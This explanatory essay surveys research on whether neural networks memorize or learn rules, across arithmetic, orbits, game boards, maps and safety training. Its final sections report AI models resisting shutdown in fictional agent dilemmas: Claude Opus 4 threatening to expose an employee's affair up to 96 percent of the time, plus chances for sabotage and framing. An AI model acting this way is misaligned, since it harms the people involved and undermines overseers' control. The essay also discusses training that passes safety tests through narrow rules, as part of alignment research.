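GSM8K is a public collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that many developers have used to test mathematical reasoning. To check for contamination, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 new questions with the same solution steps as the originals.

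Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 scored toward the high end of their range on the original questions. The drop on the new questions was largest for models such as Gemma2-9B and negligible for Llama3-8B and GPT-4o. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65 percent. The researchers suggest that test questions may have leaked into the training data. They also hypothesize that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

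*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models. The 50 versions of a question share much of its difficulty, so they carry less information than 50 unrelated questions. When the researchers allowed for this, only eight models showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely. Controlling for number size removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also lost significance under all four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python program so that the computer would do the arithmetic.

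A drop can be real without being statistically significant. With 100 original questions and an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is about 4 points, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. But the count of 21 models out of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would do better on them even without having seen them before.

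The size of the variation between versions doesn't point to memorization either. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the new questions into 50 sets of 100, and Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. If a model had an independent 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The variation does show that Gemma2-9B was unreliable on questions that need the same steps.

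Długosz and colleagues did not retest the questions with irrelevant clauses. The drops on those questions might partly reflect a habit of using all the numbers given, which is reasonable in school problems, where every number usually matters. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't measure current systems.

Passing a test like this also doesn't establish whether a model learned the intended rule. The templates are public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of versions of the same 100 questions, and the model could learn a separate procedure for each template. Each procedure would be a rule, because it is short and covers numbers the model has never seen. Together, the procedures would pass any test that changes only the names and numbers in those questions, but they would fail on questions with different steps, which the intended rule would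 cover.

### Rewording programming tasks

In *Learned or Memorized?*, published in April 2026, Djiré, Barr and colleagues tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks, altering the tasks without changing the correct answers. For tasks described in ordinary language, they rephrased the description in five increasingly different ways. For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. They measured a model's sensitivity on each task as the largest drop in performance from one level of alteration to the next.

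StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. Memorization is a plausible explanation, because StarCoder was trained on APPS. But training on a benchmark doesn't reliably produce high sensitivity. StarCoder was also trained on CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and its sensitivity there didn't stand out in the same way.

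Sensitivity was low on two benchmarks that researchers had often suspected of contamination. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns. They also suggest that a model that has seen many copies of a task may recognize it despite small changes. A memorized answer would still pass because the changes don't affect which answer is correct.

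Djiré and colleagues point out that high sensitivity can also come from a gap in the model's knowledge instead of memorization. Replacing variable names with random ones also removes useful information, because a name such as "total" indicates what the variable holds. A model that fails equally at every level has a sensitivity of zero, so low values need to be read alongside accuracy, as with LiMem.

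### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A model can also fail altered questions because it uses a collection of partial rules that work on only some inputs. Researchers have found evidence of this in how language models do arithmetic.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They first looked for the parts of each model that affect its answers to short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer's probability changed. In Llama3-8B, the parts they found accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on arithmetic. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers.

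Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One responds strongly to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them raise the correct number's score. For example, suppose one group of neurons raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. All three groups raise the score of only one number, 158, which is the answer to 226 − 68.

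The researchers sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons by type of pattern, then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that matched the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, more than on problems that didn't match. It did not fall to zero, partly because other patterns still supported the right answer.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a list of memorized sums. On average, the problems the models got wrong matched slightly more of the heuristic neurons than the ones they got right, but those neurons gave less total support to the right answer. The researchers had expected the models to fail on problems covered by too few heuristics. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the heuristics developed gradually and were already the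 main source of correct answers in the earliest copy tested. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, whereas in small networks trained only on modular addition, the rotation circuit replaces stored answers.

The researchers chose the categories of pattern themselves, and they acknowledge that the models may organize their computations differently. The models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily add digit by digit as people do on paper. Models that treat each digit as a separate token may do arithmetic differently.

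### Arithmetic by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more regular method in some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively.

They found that the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on several circles:

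a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit, and the circle with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. A line combined with a circle traces a spiral, or helix. To add two numbers a and b, the model builds the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, much as the small networks add by rotation.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Substituting the model's own representation of the right number raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. They also found that layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build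 the helix for the sum, and the later layers turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices, but they suspect that the model uses the standard trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answers in Llama3.1-8B, so they also suggest that a model may use rotation together with other methods. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix didn't capture everything the model uses to represent numbers.

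*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a method that fits both accounts. The models use slowly varying waves to find the approximate size of the answer, and quickly varying ones to find properties such as whether it is even or odd. For 36 + 59, an estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 together indicate 95.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a pattern that repeats every two numbers, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to the helix's line or its largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many important neurons in GPT-J vary with the same periods as the helix. When they replaced these neurons' activity with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with their real activity.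 Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. GPT-J's errors partly support this view, because the model gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Exact rotation would not produce these errors, though noisy rotation might.

### Partial rules in a two-part code

A description made of partial rules can be any length between that of a single rule and that of a full table. For the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, a full table takes about 76,400 bits, because each sum is between 0 and 198 and takes about 7.64 bits to list. A one-line Python program that prints the same sums takes about 400 bits.

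Three small tables can give the same results. The first gives the last digit of the sum for each pair of last digits. It has 100 entries and takes about 332 bits. The second gives the sum of each pair of tens digits and takes about 425 bits. The third shows whether each pair of last digits produces a carry and takes 100 bits.

| Partial rules in the model | Bits for the rules | Bits left to list | Total |
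|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76,400 | 76,400 |
| Last digits | 332 | 43,200 | about 43,500 |
| Last digits and tens digits | 757 | 10,000 | about 10,800 |
| Last digits, tens digits and carries | 857 | 0 | about 860 |

These figures leave out the short program that combines the tables. Each table saves far more bits than it takes to write down, because every entry applies to 100 different sums. With all three tables, the description covers every sum and is about a ninetieth as long as the list, so it counts as a rule even though it consists of small tables. With only the first two, the description gives either the right answer or one that is 10 too small, and it has to list the missing carries case by case.

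A language model's heuristics are less tidy than these tables, but they can work the same way. Each one covers many problems, and the problems they get wrong are the remainder of the code. This gives another explanation for some of the drops in accuracy on altered school problems. A model could solve 20 + 80 + 160 with partial rules that happen to work, then fail when someone changes the numbers to values for which those rules give the right answer less support. The model would appear to have memorized the original problem, although it had only incomplete rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three of their models did worse on larger numbers, the kind of change that Długosz and colleagues found in GSM-Symbolic.

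### Removing weights that few texts use

In perturbation tests, researchers infer memorization from a model's answers. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate it within the weights using the curvature of the loss. A direction in weight space has high curvature if a small move along it raises the loss sharply, and is flat if the move makes little difference.

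Earlier work had connected memorized examples with high curvature, because a small change to the weights can ruin exact recall. But different memorized examples depend on different directions in the weights. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized text and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the first direction has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.1. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected memorization to be in the directions with low average curvature.

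Their method divides a weight matrix W into pieces and ranks them by average curvature:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text. For each matrix, record the signals coming in and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss would respond to changes there.
2. Find the main directions vⱼ of the incoming signals, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients, with strengths λᵢ.
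3. Write W as a sum of pieces, one for each pair of directions. The piece for uᵢ and vⱼ has size uᵢᵀWvⱼ and an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The researchers first tried this edit on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10 percent of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6 percent of those images. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent, although it had never trained on those true labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The classifier had therefore learned a rule that worked on many of the mislabeled images, but the memorized random labels had been overriding it.

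They then edited three late layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. Before the edit, the model reproduced a set of training passages word for word 99.9 percent of the time. Afterward, it did so 3.4 percent of the time. On memorized historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell to 16.1 percent. An earlier method that needs examples of the text to be removed left 60 percent of the quotations intact. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 0.26 bits per token.

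The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one school problem, the edited model wrote the same solution steps as the original model, up to 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, while the edited model answered 220. The edit damaged the calculation but not the plan for solving the problem.

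The method doesn't establish that the model had memorized its arithmetic. It ranks weights by how much they matter across a large sample of text, and few texts require exact addition. A precise rule that the model uses only for sums would look flat on average, just as a memorized passage does. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat directions could hold precise structure like the helix as well as narrow heuristics or memorized examples.

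Their results on facts also suggest that frequency of use matters. The model has to memorize both a country's largest city and a company's chief executive. After the edit, accuracy changed by only a few points for the most common relations, such as a country and its largest city. For companies and their chief executives, among the rarest, it fell by 78 percent of its original value. The edit therefore spares some memorized facts and may remove some rules. Merullo and colleagues warn that the memorized passages may return if someone trains the edited model further.

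## A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

A model trained only on sums below 113 could learn ordinary addition and still pass every held-out test drawn from the same sums. A model could also learn an unintended rule from planetary orbits, which are a less artificial case. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity, which also explains many other motions. A network that predicts orbits well could have learned a rule like Kepler's, a rule like Newton's, or something else.

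### Training on simulated solar systems

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

On solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. One step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller. A lookup table could not do this for new systems, so the network had learned some regularity, though not necessarily Newton's law of gravity.

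### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some kinds of function over others when it has seen only a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines what happens next. If a network organizes its inputs by state, it should easily learn new quantities that depend on the state. The inductive-bias probe tests this by fine-tuning the network on many small, made-up tasks.

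The probe is simplest when there are only a few states. Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences with the labels of their states.
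3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different labelings, starting from the original network each time, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Two scores summarize the result:

R-IB = Pr[same prediction, given the same state]

D-IB = 1 − Pr[same prediction, given different states]

A network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect first score but 0 on the second, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

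The states of a solar system are continuous, so the made-up tasks for orbits were linear functions of the state. The researchers compared the fine-tuned networks with an oracle, a simple predictor given the true state. The networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

### The recovered force laws

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They first gave it the force vectors at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of the sun's eight planets, and it predicted the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To describe its predictions, they ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the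 two bodies.

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant | Includes distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | yes |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | yes |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | no |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | no |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | yes |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | no |

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

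Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. The five formulas may be poor fits to predictions that follow no short formula.

The oracle also had an advantage over the model because it received the masses directly. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions don't reveal the mass that Newton's formula needs. The fine-tuning data partly made up for this by including two known force values from every test system, which is enough in principle to work out the missing constant. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their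 masses. The recovered formula was still incorrect, m₁/exp(r), so missing information about mass doesn't explain the failure.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of them. Anyone who guessed an inverse-square law could work out the other 440 values from a single known one. The models' answers were mostly poor, but the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

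### Othello boards with the same legal moves

The probe gave similar results for the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on the moves of 20 million games, and each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99 percent of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. On the line of five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, and the best network, an older recurrent type, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

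The Othello networks seem to have grouped boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced one with the wrong pieces but the right set of legal moves. This grouping is a rule that works for the task the networks trained on, but it leaves out much of the board.

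Training on Othello games still taught the transformer something useful about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than those of a transformer without that training. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to say which player had more pieces on the board. The transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the other.

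### Why the test loss can't decide

A model's average test loss weights each sequence by how often it occurs, so the model's behavior on sequences that never occur doesn't affect the loss. Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if even unlimited data can't determine it, and *Position* argues that much of what people want from language models is non-identifiable.

The paper demonstrates this with a transformer trained on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still follow the first by adding two b's. The transformer made the numbers equal for 43.7 percent of such prompts. Two more models were trained with an extra objective, which encouraged this behavior in one and discouraged it in the other. All three reached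 the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the first rule on these prompts.

Rare inputs cause nearly the same problem as impossible ones. If one kind of prompt makes up a millionth of the data and a model's loss is 5 bits higher on each of those prompts, its average loss rises by only 0.000005 bits. Two networks for modular addition can give all the same answers with different algorithms, but a finite table covers every possible question in that task. The orbit network's loss depended only on predicted positions, so nothing in training rewarded it for representing a force. Similarly, the examples used in safety training can fit two different values.

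### Predicting an orbit without a force

Even the shortest description of the orbits may not include the law of gravity. Kepler's rules give a planet's position from five numbers: the ellipse's size a (half its longest diameter), its elongation e, its orientation, the period T, and a time t₀ when the planet was closest to the sun. To find the position at time t:

1. Calculate M = 2π(t − t₀)/T.
2. Find the angle E for which E − e sin E = M.
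3. Calculate x = a(cos E − e) and y = a√(1 − e²) sin E, then rotate the result to match the ellipse's orientation.

None of these steps uses a force or a mass. A program based on Newton's law also needs five numbers (two for the starting position, two for the starting velocity and one for the sun's mass), so description length gives no clear reason to prefer it. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving the equation in step 2.

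Newton's law would have an advantage if the planets noticeably pulled on one another, because their paths would not be exact ellipses. But the researchers left these pulls out of the simulation because they are small. Newton's law also gives the force directly, but the network didn't have to predict forces until fine-tuning.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can learn a rule based on either the orbit's ellipse or the force, depending on how many past positions they are given. The team trained small transformers on single planets orbiting a sun of fixed mass, then used linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only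 two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

The reason is that two points aren't enough to determine the ellipse by fitting a curve, but they do allow a step-by-step prediction. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something close to the last term, and for a planet of given mass, the acceleration is proportional to the force. The sun's fixed mass matters because two positions alone wouldn't reveal how strongly a sun of unknown mass pulls. The researchers therefore largely selected Newton's rule when they designed the experiment.

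Networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favor the Kepler-like rule. By the definitions used here, a network that fits an ellipse has learned a rule, because an ellipse is a short description that also covers unseen orbits. Liu and colleagues instead describe such a network as effectively memorizing its training distribution.

Liu and colleagues also found a more basic problem in the original orbit network. It treated each of 7,000 intervals along an axis as a separate symbol, with no information about which intervals were neighbors. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly (R² ≈ 0.86). A network with such imprecise coordinates would have trouble calculating distances, and the force depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in their own transformers and added noise during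 training to keep small errors from building up.

### An incoherent map of Manhattan

In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between making good predictions and learning the intended rule. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One group of routes followed shortest paths, another followed shortest paths with some variation, and a third was random. Nearly 100 percent of the predicted turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips.

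A model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has learned a correct map. The researchers describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random would still choose a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore tested whether a model accepted the same continuations after two different routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A perfect model would score 1. The models trained on the two kinds of shortest path scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the random-route model scored 0.50. The street map they reconstructed from the random-route model's directions included streets that ran in impossible directions. Replacing 1 percent of turns with random legal ones cut the shortest-path model's share of valid trips from 99 to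 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent cut it to 8 percent.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found an accurate map inside the random-route model. For 99.6 percent of intersections, the researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also edited this activity to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right turn from the new position more than half the time, which shows that it uses the map.

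Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the model losing track of its position. Training trips started 9 moves from the destination, while the trips used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves away. When a long trip was still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection grew weak, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and the score for accepting the same continuations from 0.52 to 0.69. This explanation doesn't account for the models trained on shortest paths, in which the researchers could identify only 13 and 17 percent of intersections with the same accuracy.

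A change to the training objective also helped. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues tested two random-route models of the same size, one trained with this objective and one without it. A probe predicted the next intersection correctly 94.8 percent of the time for the first model and 81.9 percent for the second.

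### What fine-tuning reaches

The taxi dispute raises the question of whether the inductive-bias probe shows what a network has learned or only what fine-tuning uses. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gives an example where the two differ. Park trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two of them. The network never saw the cities' coordinates, but its internal activity formed a recognizable world map.

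Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on them using one task at a time. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. In experiments with two tasks at once, errors in locating the new cities on the network's map were nearly ten times larger when one of the tasks was distance. Fine-tuning had stored the new cities outside the existing map. When the invented cities were part of the original training data, the network placed them as accurately as any others.

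A poor probe result therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks the intended rule. *Position* makes the related point that two models with identical outputs can respond differently to fine-tuning because their parameters differ. Vafa and colleagues study how a model learns rather than what its internal activity encodes, because people use such models as a starting point for new tasks. Even if a model encodes the law of gravity, that is of little use for new tasks unless fine-tuning draws on it.

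Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to improve both the predictions and what fine-tuning can achieve. They trained transformers on 100,000 simulated orbits. Some of the models also had to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The added task cut the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–sun distances), and the error fell in all five pairs of runs.

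The gains in learning forces were smaller. The best of nine designs used positions relative to the star and learned how its internal representation of a planet should change as the planet moved. After fine-tuning on a few force values, its predicted force directions had an average agreement of 0.544 with the true ones, compared with 0.337 for a plain transformer, where 1 is perfect and 0 corresponds to a right angle. The force always points toward the star, whose position is part of the input, so 0.544 is still far from Newton's law. Christou and colleagues found that the design with the most accurate orbit predictions in the main test was not the best at learning forces.

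## Safety training on cases and on principles

Developers of language models also want them to learn standards of conduct, which can't be stated as a formula. Anthropic describes in detail the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models in *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and uses the document in training. This standard is the intended rule, but researchers can't test a model on every situation the standard covers, and people may disagree about what it requires in a given case. Researchers can only observe the model in situations unlike its training examples or inspect its internal activity.

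### A test made of fictional dilemmas

The main test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a set of fictional dilemmas in which the model plays an agent that can use tools such as email. In the best-known dilemma, the model has the goal of serving American interests. It reads in a company's emails that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown, raise legitimate objections, or threaten to expose the affair. Other dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time.

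Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this training didn't cover how to behave as an agent, so the models relied on what they had learned from general text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a check similar to a perturbation test, the researchers changed the AI's name in a sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under other names than as Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on its name, which should not matter.

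### Training on similar cases

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on cases like those in the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach a goal by unethical means, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses (30 million tokens) in which the AI did not use such means. The average misbehavior rate on the three kinds of dilemma fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

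For a second training set, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to oppose deception and to work openly within established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The model discussed the ethics of the situation more often in these responses, and training on them cut the misbehavior rate to about 3 percent. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because some comparisons used 8,000 examples in every set and gave similar results.

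The AI avoids misconduct in both sets, so the difference must come from what else the responses contain. An AI might leave a competitor's system alone because sabotage is wrong, because another task is more urgent, or because it never considered sabotage. The action alone fits all three explanations, so an example that also states a reason is more informative about the intended rule because it excludes some of them.

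### Why a low score on familiar cases is weak evidence

With 85 million tokens of these improved cases, the misbehavior rate fell to about 1 percent. The model can't have memorized the answers, because the test cases were new. But they had the same structure as the training cases, so a narrow rule would be enough to pass, such as refusing whenever company documents offer a chance for blackmail or sabotage. If a model with this narrow rule and a model with the intended standard would each misbehave in 1 percent of the test cases, a measured rate of 1 percent gives no reason to favor either explanation. Held-out sums below 113 have the same weakness, because ordinary addition gives the right answer to all of them.

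Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior, and training on test-like cases did not improve the results. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like cases. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because developers lose a warning sign while most of the problem remains.

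Training against a test can also have broader effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods that improved a model's scores on public safety benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have excluded methods that suited only one. The held-out tests were still needed to distinguish these methods from narrower ones.

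### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient training set in Kutasov and colleagues' study, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In each example, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave advice. One user was responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity and wanted automated defenses to do more without human approval, although an earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers. The AI declined to recommend a specific limit. It suggested automating only defenses that are easy to reverse and keeping human approval for anything that could cause serious disruption.

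Training on three million tokens of this advice improved results on the dilemmas as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on the advice also showed the least misbehavior overall on the audit. It seems to have learned something that applies both to advising others and to its own actions. A narrow rule about what to do on finding compromising emails is unlikely to explain the results, because the examples didn't put the AI in that position.

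The advice was not completely independent of the test. To generate it, the researchers described the behavior that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. This choice of topic may have contributed to the result.

The different format was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, and the model did little better than one with no advice training.

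### Reciting the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution directly, by training models on artificial documents about it and on stories about AIs that behave well. The documents were written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The largest training sets had over 300 million tokens. Training with a strong emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

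A model trained this way might memorize the constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues measured how well many trained models recalled facts about the constitution, how closely their answers to open-ended questions followed it, and how often they resorted to blackmail. Models with better recall also tended to follow the constitution more closely and resort to blackmail less often. The researchers conclude that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content.

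The correlation could have another explanation. The models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both recall and conduct without one depending on the other. Later, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, improved recall but not the open-ended answers. Kutasov and colleagues don't know why.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered the open-ended questions differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. They take this to mean that the models don't fully identify with the Claude character. The difference remained after further training on answers that followed the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently store the standard as information about a character called Claude without applying all of it when it answers for itself.

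### Two values that fit the same cheese preferences

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which two values fit the same training data. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1-8B on conversations in which the AI expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. An AI could have these preferences because it favors affordable things, because it favors American things, or just because it prefers certain cheeses. More examples of the same kind would fit all three explanations equally well, so they can't identify the value behind the preferences.

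Before this fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained one copy of the model on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both copies then trained on the same cheese data. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents alone showed weaker versions of these values.

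In this experiment, two rules fit the same cases, and earlier training determined which one the model learned. In a two-part code, the documents shorten the description of one value, because the model already contains much of it, but they don't change how well either value accounts for the cheese data. When two rules otherwise tie, a slightly shorter description is enough to decide between them.

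Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models and got less consistent results. They point out that documents about affordability might make a model favor affordable things whether or not it trains on cheese preferences. To test whether the documents change what the cheese data teach, they measured how strongly each model expressed a value and calculated

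(both − cheese data only) − (documents only − neither)

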